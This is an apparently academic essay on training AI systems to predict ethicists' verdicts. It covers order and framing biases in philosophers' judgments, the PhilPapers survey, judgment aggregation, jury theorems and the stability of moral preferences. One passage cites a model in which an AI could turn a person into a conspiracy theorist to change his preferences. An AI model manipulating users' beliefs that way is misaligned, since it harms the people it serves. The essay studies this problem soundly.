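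The questionnaire ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would justify rating Push as worse than Switch, because the man's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. An ethicist who rated Push as worse could therefore use the doctrine to defend that rating. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases influenced answers in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among ethicists with PhDs, they were 62% and 29%. Every philosopher had read every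 case by this point, so the groups differed only in the order in which they had read them.

Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers were choosing principles to rationalise verdicts they had reached for other reasons. A reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that looking for the principle behind one's verdicts is a respectable way to do ethics. It is also half of what reflective equilibrium requires. Schwitzgebel replied that someone who rationalises may still arrive at the truth. But the verdicts depended on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. An ethicist could make her judgments and principles agree perfectly and still hold both because a computer happened to show her Push first.

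The order of cases clearly affects philosophers' verdicts, but its influence on their principles is much less certain. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second experiment that again found a large order effect on the trolley verdicts, but this time the effect did not carry over to the doctrine. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the rest. The questionnaire had changed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research answered a version close to the original, too few to show whether the effect had disappeared. There was some sign that the cases influenced a different principle. Philosophers who had read about someone dropping a man through a trapdoor were more likely than those who had read Push to say that harming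 a person face to face is better than harming from a distance (32% against 22%).

### Philosophers who already knew the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 experiment to give expertise its best chance. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and told them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. That group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley problem, compared with 49 for the rest.

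The extra time did not reduce the order effect. Across all participants, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as those of other academics. The effect was not detectably smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who claimed a stable opinion on the subject, or the 20% who claimed expertise in it. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated both acts the same rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second, and among other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift may well be due to chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups.

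The experiment also included Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with slightly different numbers. 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. Tversky and Kahneman's own participants had split in almost the same way, so a PhD in philosophy seems to have made little difference. The psychologist David Mandel defends such answers by arguing that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe option more attractive. But experts who know the problem should also know that the numbers are exact. And if Mandel were right, the wording should have mattered just as much when participants met a second problem with the opposite wording, but their preferences moved towards an even split.

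Regina Rini, a philosopher who works on moral psychology, found the earlier results puzzling for another reason. If somebody asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the distant poor, he would remember his answer, because he has written about the question for forty years. Rini wondered why philosophers didn't remember their answers to the trolley problem in the same way. She suggests that some had never formed an opinion and others knew that theirs fluctuated. Neither is a problem for philosophy if those people don't base arguments on their reactions to trolley cases. The 2015 result seems to count against this, because philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no steadier. Rini answers that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so a survey question is a poor way to find the people whose work depends on such intuitions.

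She may be right about the leading specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order of the cases would have changed the verdict of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, though they have no evidence that the effect disappears at any level of expertise. This helps a verdict predictor only if its designers can limit the panel to people like Thomson. They might manage that for trolley cases, but a panel of philosophers who have spent decades on whether to delete a digital mind would be very small.

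### Tests of other biases

Tobia and colleagues tested whether moral judgments about an act depend on who performs it. They gave 62 philosophers with PhDs a story by Bernard Williams in which an army captain is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare the rest if a foreign visitor kills one of them. In one version the visitor is "you" and in the other he is called Jim. Of the philosophers, 36% said that "you" are obliged to shoot, but only 9% said that Jim is. Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for Jim. In a trolley case given to a second group of 49 philosophers, 89% thought that "you" may flip the switch and 64% thought that John may. An earlier study of students had found the reverse.

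These figures come from small samples. If about half of the 62 philosophers read each version, 9% is three people. Horvath and Wiegmann later tested the effect in a much more sensitive experiment and concluded that it probably does not exist in either group. Another team had also failed to reproduce it. If the effect were real, it would count against the expertise defence, because training would have replaced one bias with another.

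Personality is a different kind of influence because it stays the same throughout a questionnaire. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked German participants whether someone can act freely in a universe where earlier events determine everything. Compatibilists say yes. The participants also took a personality test and a quiz about the free will debate. People who knew more leaned towards incompatibilism, but warmth, one component of extraversion, predicted compatibilist answers even after the researchers took knowledge into account. Warmth explained about 5% of the variation in answers, a correlation of roughly 0.22, and its influence was about as strong as among lay people.

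That is a weak relationship in a small sample, and a good score on a ten-item quiz doesn't establish the expertise of someone who has spent a career on free will. If the result holds, though, a panel with more extraverts would be more compatibilist, and repeating the survey would not expose the bias because warm philosophers would give the same answers each time.

Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested a claim by the philosopher Peter Unger about the pushing dilemma. Most people, including most moral philosophers, think it wrong to push the heavy person in front of the train. Unger predicted that they would change their minds if the dilemma included further options that have no bearing on whether pushing is right. Participants, who included expert moral philosophers, rated pushing higher when such options were added. If the same effect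 holds in the case of the company's server, ethicists' verdicts on deleting the digital mind could depend on which other options were listed, even ones nobody would choose.

Horvath and Wiegmann report the widest test so far, run with moral philosophers and lay people, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They built a moral scenario around each of five known biases. In one, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Both groups had read the same story and knew that the noise would save the swimmers and kill the fisherman.

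Averaged over the five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but not significantly so. Philosophers were less biased than lay people in two of the scenarios, the shark and a version of the disease problem, and there was no significant difference in the other three. Only the advantage on the disease problem would remain significant after correcting for testing five biases. Even on that problem, the wording still affected philosophers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no advantage on the same kind of problem. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the most one could hope for is a piecemeal expertise defence, which says that philosophers resist particular biases in particular circumstances. Identifying those biases requires empirical research.

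### Where philosophical skill might lie

Philosophers' judgments may still be fairly steady. Changing the order of the trolley cases moved their answers by 19 points, but most philosophers could have been unaffected, and opinions of Push hardly changed. Schwitzgebel grants this but worries that a philosopher who resists one influence may be open to another, and that even a 20% chance that a judgment is unstable matters in an argument that depends on several judgments. The experimental conditions were also artificial, because philosophers at work seldom judge several cases within a few minutes.

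Another reply drops the claim that philosophers have better first reactions. Their skill might lie in what they do next, such as noticing that two verdicts conflict or finding an argument's hidden assumption. In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) argue that a more precise account of philosophical expertise can partially vindicate the defence. *Forming Impressions*, a series of posts on expertise in perception and intuition, adds that reasoning can change intuitions themselves. On this view, much of philosophy is people talking each other into better intuitions, which doesn't require any of them to be an expert on wrongness.

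This defence has some merit, because a philosopher who reads Thomson's papers on the trolley problem learns distinctions that no survey respondent could produce in 40 seconds. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to think of opposing arguments, and this did not make their judgments steadier. A defender must therefore say that the skill requires weeks of work or debate with colleagues. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

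If the defender is right, a survey of philosophers' verdicts covers the part of their work where their training shows least. Their arguments would then be more useful to an AI than the survey percentages. But the arguments still need premises, and some of those premises are verdicts about cases.

### Machery and Williamson

Edouard Machery thinks philosophers should stop relying on most of those verdicts. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that the cases philosophers favour have features that make judgment unreliable. They describe situations that people seldom or never meet, and they contain vivid but irrelevant details. They also separate properties that normally go together. Violence normally does more harm than good, for example, but in Push it does not. Since most philosophical cases share these features, Machery extends his doubts from the cases experimenters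 have tested to similar untested ones. He would suspend judgment about all of them, but he does not extend his doubts to everyday judgments.

The digital mind closely fits Machery's description. Nobody has met one, and it can remember and converse but has no body and possibly no feelings. On Machery's view, we should disregard a forecast that 70% of ethicists would condemn deleting it, however accurate the forecast is.

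Timothy Williamson defended philosophers' judgments about cases in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He denied that they come from a special faculty of intuition. Judging that the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time takes the same ability as judging whether a neighbour knows that the train is late. The ability is just applied to an imagined situation, as it is whenever people think about what would happen if things were different. General distrust of such judgments would therefore extend to ordinary ones, including those psychologists need to interpret their experiments, and would leave very few judgments to rely on. In a 2011 article on philosophical expertise and the burden of proof, he added that critics had to show that philosophical training makes no difference, since nobody assumes this about training in law or physics.

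The experiments have partly met that demand for a few kinds of moral dilemma, but much less so for judgments about knowledge, where even the evidence that lay people's judgments are unstable has mostly failed to replicate. Machery can accept that one ability handles both everyday and imagined cases and still doubt that it works equally well in both, just as eyesight is less reliable in fog than in daylight. The dispute is then about how far one can generalise from the tested cases to the rest. Experimenters tend to choose cases that they expect to be unstable, so the results probably overstate how unstable a typical philosophical verdict is, although the questions on which an AI would most need help are also atypical.

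Williamson later argued in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) that people judge many cases by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work and that they apply without noticing. To decide whether "if it rained, they cancelled the match" is true, for instance, people suppose that it rained and then ask whether the match went ahead. Williamson thinks this shortcut works well in daily life but leads to contradictions if trusted everywhere. Philosophers who treat its results as data will complicate their theories to fit them, as a careless statistician draws a wiggly curve through every point, including the errors. Williamson would rather keep a simple and powerful theory and reject some of the verdicts.

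Machery's evidence is that judgments differ between groups of people or change with the order and wording of the cases, which surveys can detect. But if all philosophers share a misleading heuristic, they could give the same wrong verdict whatever the order or wording, and only a good theory would reveal the mistake.

### What a model would learn from expert verdicts

A model trained on philosophers' answers would learn their errors along with their insights, because the data don't distinguish between them. If the training data came from the 2012 experiment with no record of the order, the model would have the same problem with the doctrine of double effect as with lay verdicts on the side track. With equal numbers of philosophers in each order, its best forecast of support would be 49%, midway between 70% and 28%. That would suggest an evenly divided profession, even though each group had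 a clear majority.

Training on published philosophy instead of surveys might not avoid the problem, because philosophers also met these cases in a particular order. Thomson introduced a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the one. Many philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in this case. Michael Otsuka has suggested that they think so because they first met it alongside the case with an ordinary side track. When he showed students a case like Push first and then a looping case, most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was wrong. This was a show of hands in a lecture, and a preliminary search by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order of cases in published papers and the conclusions those papers reached. But if Otsuka is right,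 a model trained on the whole literature would learn judgments shaped by the order in which philosophers met the cases, and there is no literature based on a different order to compare them with.

Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same across different orders, wordings and lists of options would remove some of these errors, but not those that come from shared heuristics. If ethicists judge the program on the company's server mainly by how much it talks like a person, however the question is put, the 70% forecast will pass every stability test. A model that corrected for this shortcut would predict the ethicists' judgments less accurately, so training would push it back towards their mistake.

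## What to predict when experts disagree

Suppose designers kept only the verdicts that stay the same under every change of order and wording. There would often still be no single expert verdict for a model to predict, because ethicists who each answer consistently can disagree with each other. The designers must therefore choose what the model should predict, and how hard that choice is depends on how much philosophers disagree.

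### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

The best evidence comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, in which Bourget and Chalmers asked academics around the world 100 philosophical questions. They invited the regular faculty of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

Each respondent received 40 main questions and ten more drawn at random from a list of 60, and could then answer the other 50. Most questions offered a few standard positions. Respondents could accept a position or lean towards it, endorse several at once, write in an alternative, or say that they didn't know the topic well enough. The published percentages count leaning towards a view as accepting it, and leave out people who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it.

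The respondents were not a random sample. Philosophers who publish mainly on metaphysics and epistemology were about 1.5 times as common among them as in the target group, and women were about 0.8 times as common. Correcting for gender and specialisation moved most results by less than three percentage points, but nobody can correct for unknown differences between the 23% who answered and the rest. The optional questions also attracted enthusiasts: 43% of all who saw the question said they would choose immortality, compared with 37% of those who had to answer it. The questions came from the mostly analytic Western tradition, and four fifths of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers.

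The survey results are somewhat reassuring about order effects. Among respondents who chose one of the two main answers, those who had already considered pushing a man off a footbridge were about 12 percentage points less likely to divert a trolley. But when Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, only two showed an effect strong enough to pass a threshold that about one pair would be expected to pass by chance. The trolley cases seem to be unusually sensitive to order, at least compared with broad questions on which philosophers have had years to form a view.

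### Where philosophers agree and where they split

These are the results on some questions that matter for an AI's values. The percentages don't add up to 100% because some people answered "other" or endorsed more than one view.

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
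| Divert the trolley to save five and kill one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Push the man to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39%, one box 31% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48%, only other animal products are 26%, neither is 18% |
| Theory of consciousness | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Accept 39%, reject 27% |

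Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Two-boxers point out that the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes always gains $1,000, while one-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave as millionaires. About 40% of respondents skipped this question or said they didn't know the topic. Of the rest, 39% would take both boxes, which is 23% of everyone who completed the survey.

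The split over consciousness affects whether experts would consider the digital mind on the company's server conscious. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, so a suitable program could be conscious. Identity theorists equate mental states with physical states of the brain, which a program may not have.

Philosophers do agree on some things. Among those who answered, 95% accepted that adult humans are conscious, 89% accepted that cats are, and 82% rejected the idea that the AI systems of 2020 were. 80% accepted that there is an external world we can know about. On practical ethics, 82% thought abortion permissible in the first trimester and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. The argument's first premise, that expert verdicts are widely shared, is reasonable for questions like these, but it fails for most of the theories philosophers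 use to explain their verdicts. For example, 24% still said that knowledge is justified true belief, despite the Gettier cases.

### Majorities, distributions and single philosophers

A model trained only on the majority view would learn that deleting the digital mind is wrong, and it would learn the same thing whether the majority was 51%, the forecast 70%, or 95%. Often no view has a majority. A model trained on the most popular answer instead would learn functionalism, which two thirds of the philosophers surveyed did not endorse.

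A model that predicts the whole distribution of answers preserves the minority view, but it doesn't show which views go together. 19% of respondents were theists and 13% thought early abortion impermissible. Those figures alone are compatible with no overlap between the two groups, but Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of −0.65 between theism and thinking abortion permissible, which shows that the groups overlap heavily. A distribution also doesn't settle what an AI should do. If the AI drew its answer at random from the forecast each time, it would delete the program three times in ten, and no ethicist recommends that policy.

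Copying one philosopher avoids both problems. The model would learn views that fit together about as well as that philosopher's do, along with the reasons for them. But it would leave out everyone else's views and reproduce that philosopher's mistakes. The designers would also have to pick the philosopher, and a consequentialist designer would probably pick a consequentialist.

A compromise might satisfy more people. The company could copy the program to cheap storage and leave it switched off, which few ethicists would put first but most might accept. But this wouldn't answer the original question of whether deleting the program is wrong. Choosing a compromise also requires judging how bad each side would consider each outcome. Someone who thinks deletion is murder may think that switching the program off indefinitely is nearly as bad. And some disputes have no middle position, such as Newcomb's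 problem, where the only options are to take one box or both.

### Whether specialists know better

Asking only the philosophers who work on a question, though it seems natural, discards the views of outsiders and sometimes changes the answer completely. Leaving aside "other" answers, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Of specialists in decision theory, 23% would take one box in Newcomb's problem, compared with 46% of the rest.

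Specialists may disagree with other philosophers because they have understood arguments their colleagues haven't read, or because people choose a field based on what they already believe. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap over God, since religious belief is an obvious reason to take up the philosophy of religion. It is less likely to explain the gap over Newcomb's problem, because few people start graduate school with strong views about it. But decision theorists may also have picked up their field's majority view from their teachers. Bourget and Chalmers note that their data don't show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise. A study that followed students from before they specialised could help to determine which.

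Decision theorists on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, have reached a different answer to Newcomb's problem from academic decision theorists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, asks why the two groups disagree so much. Both have thought about the problem far more than most philosophers have. A designer who wants the specialists' verdict must decide which group counts, and can't do that by checking who has been right before.

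It isn't even clear which specialism is relevant to the digital mind. In the Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, and philosophers ask whether anything there understands the language. Among specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science, 40% said yes, compared with 19% of other philosophers. An AI that deferred to those specialists might be more likely to conclude that the program has a mind than one that deferred to the profession as a whole. Whom to defer to matters much less on the trolley problem. Specialists in normative ethics favoured diverting the trolley by 88% to 12%, and other philosophers by 82% to 18%.

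### How majorities can contradict themselves

Majority verdicts can be inconsistent even when every expert is consistent. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) traces the modern study of this problem to an example about three judges in a contract case. A case with three ethicists considering the company's server has the same structure. They agree that deleting the program is wrong if and only if the program is conscious and it is wrong to delete a conscious program to free up space.

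| | The program is conscious | Deleting a conscious program for space is wrong | Deleting this program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist B | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent except the last, where the majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This result is known as the discursive dilemma. A predictor that forecast every majority correctly would reproduce the contradiction. The company would find no objection to deleting the program if it asked the predictor about deletion directly, but it would keep the program if it asked about the premises and drew the conclusion itself.

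Designers could resolve the conflict by counting votes only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. The AI would then refuse to delete the program, even though two of the three ethicists think deletion is permissible. If designers counted only votes on the conclusion, the AI would follow that majority, but it would have no agreed reason for its action and so no guide to the next case. Voting on the premises seems better when different people are competent to judge different premises, such as scientists on consciousness and ethicists on what we owe to conscious beings. It seems worse if the ethicists judge whole situations better than principles.

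Drawing answers at random doesn't reliably make them consistent. In the example, the model forecasts that two thirds of experts accept each premise and one third accept the conclusion. If it drew each answer separately with those probabilities, the set would be consistent only 52% of the time (14/27).

The difficulty is not limited to majority voting. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked like these, no rule for combining verdicts can satisfy four conditions at once. Such a rule would have to work for any combination of consistent individual verdicts, always produce a complete and consistent set, treat everyone equally, and settle each question by the same method, using only the verdicts on that question. Later work showed that dropping the equal-treatment condition leaves only rules that copy one person, a solution List calls "degenerate and unappealing".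 For a verdict predictor, the condition to question is that each question be settled separately, because researchers would normally train and score the predictor on one answer at a time.

The contradiction may not arise in practice. Majority verdicts are consistent if the experts can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Philosophers as a whole don't line up like this. Bourget and Chalmers looked for the dimensions that best explain the answers to their survey, and the strongest dimension accounted for only 12% of the variation. A panel might still line up this way on a few closely related questions.

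The AI could also avoid the contradiction in the table by adopting a verdict only when more than two thirds of experts share it. If three verdicts each had that much support, fewer than a third of the experts would reject each one, so at least one expert would have to accept all three. A consistent expert can't do that if the three conflict. But this rule leaves the AI without an answer to most questions. Leaving aside a question on methods, only six of the survey's 40 main questions have an answer with that much support, and the trolley problem is not one of them.

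### When a majority is likely to be right

Consistency is a modest aim, since a consistent set of verdicts can be false throughout. The usual argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that three judges each have a probability *p* of being right, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

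*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 + 0.432), more often than any one judge. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288). The effect is larger in bigger groups, and with 101 judges the figures are about 98% and 2%.

Applying the theorem directly to philosophers gives absurdly confident results. In the survey, 1,067 philosophers favoured moral realism and 449 favoured anti-realism. Suppose they judged independently, each had a 51% chance of being right whichever view is true, and the two views were equally likely beforehand. The odds would then be about 50 billion to one in favour of realism, but changing the 51% to 49% would make them about 50 billion to one against it.

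The main problem is the assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other but doesn't make them independent in the sense the theorem requires, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. Anything that misleads one voter is likely to mislead the others. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in many expert panels, where everyone studies the same evidence.

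To see what shared training does, suppose that philosophers all learn from the same textbooks. On three quarters of questions the books are helpful, and each philosopher is right 70% of the time. On the remaining quarter they are misleading, and each is right only 30% of the time. The average philosopher is still right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But the majority performs quite differently from one made up of independent judges:

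| Number of judges | Independent | Same textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 75% |

Even when philosophers share the same training, the majority is more reliable than a single philosopher. But once the panel is large, adding more people with the same education doesn't help, because the majority can be no more reliable than the books they all learned from. A predictor trained on the judgments of ten thousand philosophers would have the same limit.

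In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) is less worried about independence, since philosophers usually weigh arguments for themselves instead of following a leader, but doubts that they are right more than half the time. People tend to find evidence for their existing opinions more convincing than evidence against them. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies of whether it deters murder, and each side thought the study that supported its view was better. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias. If philosophers mostly become more confident in their initial views, the majority will be right only when most of them started out right.

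Smith concludes that agreement on many philosophical questions gives us no reason to believe the answer. That seems too strong as a general claim, since philosophers do sometimes abandon views they built their careers on, and most of the experiments studied people who weren't philosophers. But Smith does identify the questions on which a majority deserves the least trust. He expects the bias to be stronger on questions about God, government or the good life than on technical ones, because people already have opinions on those subjects. Few ethicists have a lifelong conviction about deleting programs, which counts in favour of their verdicts, but their answer may follow from a conviction many of them do have about whether a machine could ever be conscious.

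### Why experts disagree

A 60–40 split looks the same whatever produced it, but the right response for an AI depends on the cause.

Experts sometimes disagree because they lack evidence. Asked which beings are conscious, 65% of philosophers accepted that some fish are and 15% rejected it, while for worms, 24% accepted it and 47% rejected it. Better knowledge of nervous systems might reduce this disagreement. If ethicists disagree about the digital mind because nobody has examined how it works, the AI should postpone the deletion and ask for an examination. The delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of learning something is worth more than the cost of storing the mind.

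More evidence will not help much if the experts start from different assumptions. A theist and an atheist may accept the same facts about embryos and still disagree about abortion. In such cases an AI can look for an action acceptable under several sets of assumptions, or tell the company which assumption leads to which verdict. It should not present one side's answer as the result of neutral expertise.

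Some experts disagree because they interpret the question differently. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives the example of a presidential election in which some voters choose the candidate who would best promote the public good and others choose the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, one ethicist may call deletion "wrong" because it harms the program, while another says it is "not wrong" because no one would deserve blame for it. They might agree about everything if asked the two questions separately. In such cases, the AI should ask what the company means, and the predictor should forecast answers to each version of the question.

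There may also be no fact to disagree about. If "deletion is wrong" expresses an attitude, as some anti-realists think, ethicists who disagree about it are not making competing estimates of anything, and Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. Their disagreement then shows what they care about, and combining their verdicts is more like settling a dispute fairly than estimating a fact. In that case it is hard to see why only ethicists should have a say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anti-realists can still accept that there is a correct answer, because a society's moral standards could supply one if they existed before the vote.

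A predictor could help tell these causes apart if its designers had it forecast verdicts assuming that the program is conscious, assuming that it isn't, and with "wrong" defined in different ways. If ethicists split 70–30 on the original question but 95–5 once they assume that the program is conscious, the dispute is mostly about consciousness. If the split stays at 70–30 throughout, the AI has less reason to wait for neuroscientists to learn more about consciousness.

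### Whether the split is a probability

Predicting the distribution of expert views is useful even if nobody knows which side is right. The prediction can show an AI that a question is controversial, and it may be more accurate than a philosopher's estimate. In their report on the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about the distribution of views in their own profession. An engineer who asks one ethicist what most ethicists think could therefore easily get the wrong answer.

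Many decisions also don't depend on the exact probability. Suppose keeping the program does one unit of harm, and deleting it does ten units if deletion is wrong. Keeping it is then better if the probability that deletion is wrong exceeds 10%. If 70% of ethicists call deletion wrong, an AI can reasonably keep the program without deciding whether the true probability is 40% or 90%. But if the program is crowding out a hospital's records and keeping it does eight units of harm, the threshold rises to 80%. The AI would then need to know how strongly the ethicists' split indicates that deletion is wrong, because a probability of 70% would favour deletion and 85% would favour keeping the program.

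The split among experts may not closely match the probability that an answer is true. If every one of a hundred ethicists is 60% confident that deletion is wrong, all of them will lean towards "wrong" and the survey will show 100% agreement, even though each thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer is false. Asking for their degrees of confidence would fix that error, but the result would still depend on which experts were asked. Theists make up 19% of all the philosophers surveyed and 78% of the philosophers of religion, and these can't both be the probability that God exists. Asking for degrees of confidence also wouldn't reveal how much of the agreement comes from shared textbooks.

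Researchers never find out which ethicists were right, so they can't check whether views with 70% support are right about 70% of the time. An AI can still use the split among ethicists to tell which questions are contested, but any probability it assigns to a moral claim will depend on an assumption about how reliable ethicists are.

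## What to predict when judgments change

A survey of ethicists, however large, records only what they thought when they answered it. Suppose one of them says on Monday that deleting the digital mind would be wrong, and on Friday that it would be permissible. She may have been nearly undecided both times. She may have spent the week reading news stories that described the program as a waste of disk space. Or she may have read an accurate technical report showing that its requests to stay running were scripted by its developers.

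If the judgment was a close call, the change is noise. It has no particular direction, and she might change back next week, so a designer should average the two answers. If the news stories changed her mind, the change is distortion, because it has a direction but its cause has no bearing on whether deletion is wrong. The designer should then keep Monday's answer. If the report changed her mind, the change is an improvement, and the designer should keep Friday's answer.

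The record is "wrong, permissible" in all three cases. Asking her again would help identify noise, since a change that lasts through ten more surveys is probably not a slip. But the news stories could have changed her mind as permanently as the report did.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find the same difficulty in a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a believer he would always want to see them. Most people would side with the present Bob. But if the AI instead gave Bob a taste for difficult music, the influence might seem welcome, even with all the numbers in the model unchanged. The numbers may therefore not be enough to determine which preferences an AI should serve.

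### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report the largest study of how moral judgments change from day to day. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart.

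Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The facts were in a different order, and the patients sometimes switched sides of the screen, so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. The researchers used these pairs to calculate response stability, the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80%.

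On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs where seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. These figures probably slightly overstate people's consistency. Somebody who tossed a coin each of the six times they saw a pair would still give their most common answer 66% of the time on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

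Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which reports two smaller studies. The studies analyzed answers from 19 and 52 people, who each took part in up to ten sessions. In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on three easy ones. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

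In the later study, people's answers were least stable when their own weighting of the facts made the two patients nearly equal. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability depends on how people deliberate, and so isn't just random noise. But people who think a choice is close may well answer differently each time without having learned anything, and a predictor should treat those changes as noise whatever mental process causes them.

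### Whether people change how they decide

A person could give steady answers to the six repeated pairs and still change how they decide. To measure this, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. If *o* is the share of pairs on which the two models agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, model stability is

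(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their stability is 0.70. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Some of the apparent change comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this by simulating people who applied one fixed rule in every session. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions agreed on about 89% of pairs for a simulated person and 80% for a real one. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would have appeared even if they had never changed how they decided.

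Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 people in a group that was stable on both and 153 in a group that was unstable on both. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 that they trained on everyone's answers together, though this model made more errors in every group. In three out of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training. All this happened within two weeks, and the participants were lay people with nothing at stake.

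People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The researchers could not tell which, and they recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

### How noise limits accuracy

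Noise puts a ceiling on how well any model can predict a single answer. Suppose that an ethicist has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but slips and gives the opposite answer with probability *s*, independently each time. She repeats herself when she slips on neither occasion or on both, so the probability that two answers match is

(1 − *s*)² + *s*²

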